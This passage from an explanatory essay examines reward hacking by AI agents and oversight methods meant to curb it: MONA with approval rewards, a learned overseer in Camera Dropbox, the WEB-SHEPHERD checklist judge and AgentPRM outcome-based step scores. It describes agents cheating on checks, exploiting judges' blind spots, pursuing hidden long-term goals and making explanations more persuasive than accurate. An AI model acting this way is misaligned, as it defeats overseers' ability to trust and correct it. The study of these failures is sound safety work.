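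The overseer's scores have to pick out this email from thousands that sound just as sensible and achieve nothing, because nothing in the agent's objective rewards it for a finished aeroplane. The more proposals training searches through for approval, the better the overseer has to be at telling them apart. Suppose the scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The most overrated of eight useless proposals will typically score about 0.14 too high, so the useful one needs a lead of roughly that size to be likely to win. With 1,000 useless proposals, it needs a lead of about 0.32.

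The critic thinks an overseer would have the most trouble judging steps that gather information, since their value depends on something the agent doesn't know yet. An overseer could redo much of the project before each judgement, but then there would be little point in having the agent.

This objection is strong for long research projects but weak for tasks like cancelling a meeting, where an overseer can understand the situation in seconds. Many misjudgements in routine computer work are also easy to correct. If an overseer approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, they can approve going back at the next step. The critic also thought that rewarding approved steps might not reduce the performance of the AI systems of the time, and might even improve it, because they weren't yet good at working things out for themselves.

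The critic's other main worry is that an agent could come to pursue long-term goals even though training never rewards them directly. Predicting what will happen later helps an agent predict what an overseer will approve, so training could strengthen an interest in later events. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent might act on that interest against the overseer's wishes. Farquhar and colleagues agree that removing the incentive for multi-step reward hacking doesn't guarantee that an agent won't do it.

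Filan raised a related objection from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. An overseer who approves the first paragraph of a book is imagining the finished book. If they expect it to sell well but don't realise it will be propaganda for AI, their approval rewards the first step of a harmful plan. Lindner's general view is that the early steps of such plans usually look strange, and would have to look at least as good to the overseer as those of an honest plan. That is plausible for tampering with a checking script, but less so for a book that begins well.

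A more ordinary version of the danger appears in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, where reviewers accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. If the reward had depended on their approval, they would probably have rewarded the agent for estimating a ticket price it couldn't find. If the agent is allowed to explain each step before the overseer scores it, training could also gradually make the explanations more persuasive without making them more accurate.

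### How predictable an approved agent is

An approval reward makes an agent's steps understandable to the overseer who approves them, but not necessarily predictable. The overseer can choose how predictable the steps should be by setting the scores. MONA's best policy always takes the highest-scoring step, so if the overseer gives the usual click 0.9 and the search box 0.85, a well-trained agent will always use the usual click. If the overseer gives the command 0.95 because it is quicker, the agent will send the command instead. A matching reward gives every unfamiliar step a low score, so it leaves the overseer without this choice.

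### Replacing the perfect overseer

In the Camera Dropbox experiments, the approval scores came from a computed policy that played the game perfectly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this ideal overseer with a learned one. Two simple models estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the probability of cheating for each action, and the approval score was the difference between these probabilities. The first two rows of the table come from data that DeepMind released.

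| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent didn't cheat, but it rarely completed the task either. Heath notes that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The best run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiments, and most settings were run only once. Longer training could produce a competent agent or a cheating one. The result does show that MONA's performance in this game depended on good approval scores, which are hard to get for real work.

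### Scoring progress against a checklist

An overseer who can't judge every click may still be able to say what a task has to achieve along the way. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, trained a judging model for web agents that turns the user's instruction into a checklist, usually of three to five subgoals. For each action an agent proposes, the judge estimates whether each item is complete, in progress or neither. With $L$ items, the score is

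$$r = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{complete}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P_l(\text{in progress})\right].$$

The researchers kept the items broad so that the judge wouldn't require a particular order of actions. For example, applying two search filters is a single item called "filtering".

A checklist for the calendar task might have two items, "find next week's meeting" and "cancel it". Once the meeting is open, the first item is complete and the second is in progress, so the score is 0.75 whether the agent clicked forward or searched. A command that does everything at once scores 1. "All events" also scores 1, unless a third item about leaving the other meetings alone lowers its score to about 0.67. The wording of the items also affects the score. If the first item were "open next week's calendar page", the single command would lose credit for skipping a page it didn't need.

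An observer with the checklist can therefore predict the stages of the work but not the clicks between them. That may be a reasonable level of detail to ask for, since Wang and colleagues found that people and agents who finished a task went through much the same stages but took very different actions.

The judge is less neutral between routes than its checklist suggests. Kim and colleagues trained it on human experts' steps paired with "rejected" actions, which were model proposals that differed from the expert's. They used rules to filter out valid alternatives but acknowledge that some rejected actions may have been valid. The main accuracy test also counts the judge as correct when it ranks the expert's action above four others. A judge that is supposed to measure progress could therefore still partly favor the steps experts took.

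The judge was still useful. When it chose among five actions proposed by GPT-4o-mini, the agent's success rate on 165 web tasks rose from 23.6% to 34.5%. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave 24.2% with a checklist and 15.8% without one. These are old models, and the judge only selected actions. Kim and colleagues left training an agent on the judge's scores to future work, so the study doesn't show how reliable the scores would be if an agent learned to exploit them.

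The judge's most common mistakes suggest how an agent might try to exploit it. The judge sometimes failed to account for what earlier actions had done, or wrote checklist items for features the website didn't have. It also gave low scores to information-gathering steps, such as scrolling down to information that was about to appear. The critic of approval expected overseers to undervalue steps like these.

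### Step scores that come from outcomes

A developer can also get a score for every step without an overseer or a checklist, by estimating how often the step leads to success. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that actions in agent tasks are rarely just right or wrong, since an agent that clicks the wrong link can usually go back. Their process reward model instead learns a value $Q(s_t,a_t)$, the expected final reward after action $a_t$ if the agent carries on as it normally does. They also train the model to predict progress, which in their setting is the change in this value from one step to the next:

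$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

The agent attempts many tasks, and a check scores only the finished attempts. The training procedure then uses those scores and the model's own estimates to assign a value to each step, without a person judging whether the step was a good idea.

The result rewards outcomes, although it looks like process supervision. Suppose an agent on the calendar's last menu has a 70% chance of passing the check. Choosing "this event only" raises that chance to 95%. Choosing "all events" does the same if the agent is good at recreating the other meetings afterwards, so both clicks get the same value and a progress score of 0.25. In the example with ten meetings, changing the setting raises the expected share marked as done from 70% to 100%. Once the agent has tried this a few times, the model will learn to give that change a very high score.

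Using these scores for approval in MONA would therefore bring back multi-step reward hacking, even if training optimized only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues rule out step scores that depend on observed consequences. The term "process reward" covers scores that depend on outcomes and scores that don't, so a developer has to check where the scores come from. If changing the outcome check would change the score for an earlier step, that step's reward depends on outcomes.

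Such a judge also does little to make the agent predictable. An observer can expect the agent to aim for a result that passes the check, but the judge doesn't score a familiar route higher than a strange one that works equally well. The judge can also give bad steps high scores, either because they lead to results that wrongly pass the outcome check or because its own estimates are wrong. Choudhury saw this when an agent's scores from a similar model kept rising while its success rate fell.

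The advantage of this method is performance. Xi and colleagues used several judges to guide a search through a simulated online shop. A narrow search kept the best two partial routes and tried two next steps from each, while a wide search kept eight routes and tried eight next steps from each.

| Judge | Small agent, narrow search | Small agent, wide search | Larger agent, narrow search | Larger agent, wide search |
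|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts only whether the whole attempt succeeds | 19.5% | 8.0% | 51.0% | 57.0% |
| Estimates each step's value | 30.0% | 57.5% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| Estimates value and progress | 30.5% | 62.5% | 61.0% | 76.0% |

The judge of whole attempts made the small agent worse when it had more options to choose from. Xi and colleagues suggest that mistaken high scores or reward hacking may explain this kind of decline, since a wider search is more likely to find an action that the judge overrates. Their own judge kept improving results, and in two other simulated environments it also worked better than the alternatives as a reward for reinforcement learning. A purchase in the simulated shop doesn't affect any colleagues, so the check can cover most of what matters. If the check is a calendar script that ignores people's inboxes, a more accurate estimate of success would only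 make the agent better at finding routes that pass, including Route D.
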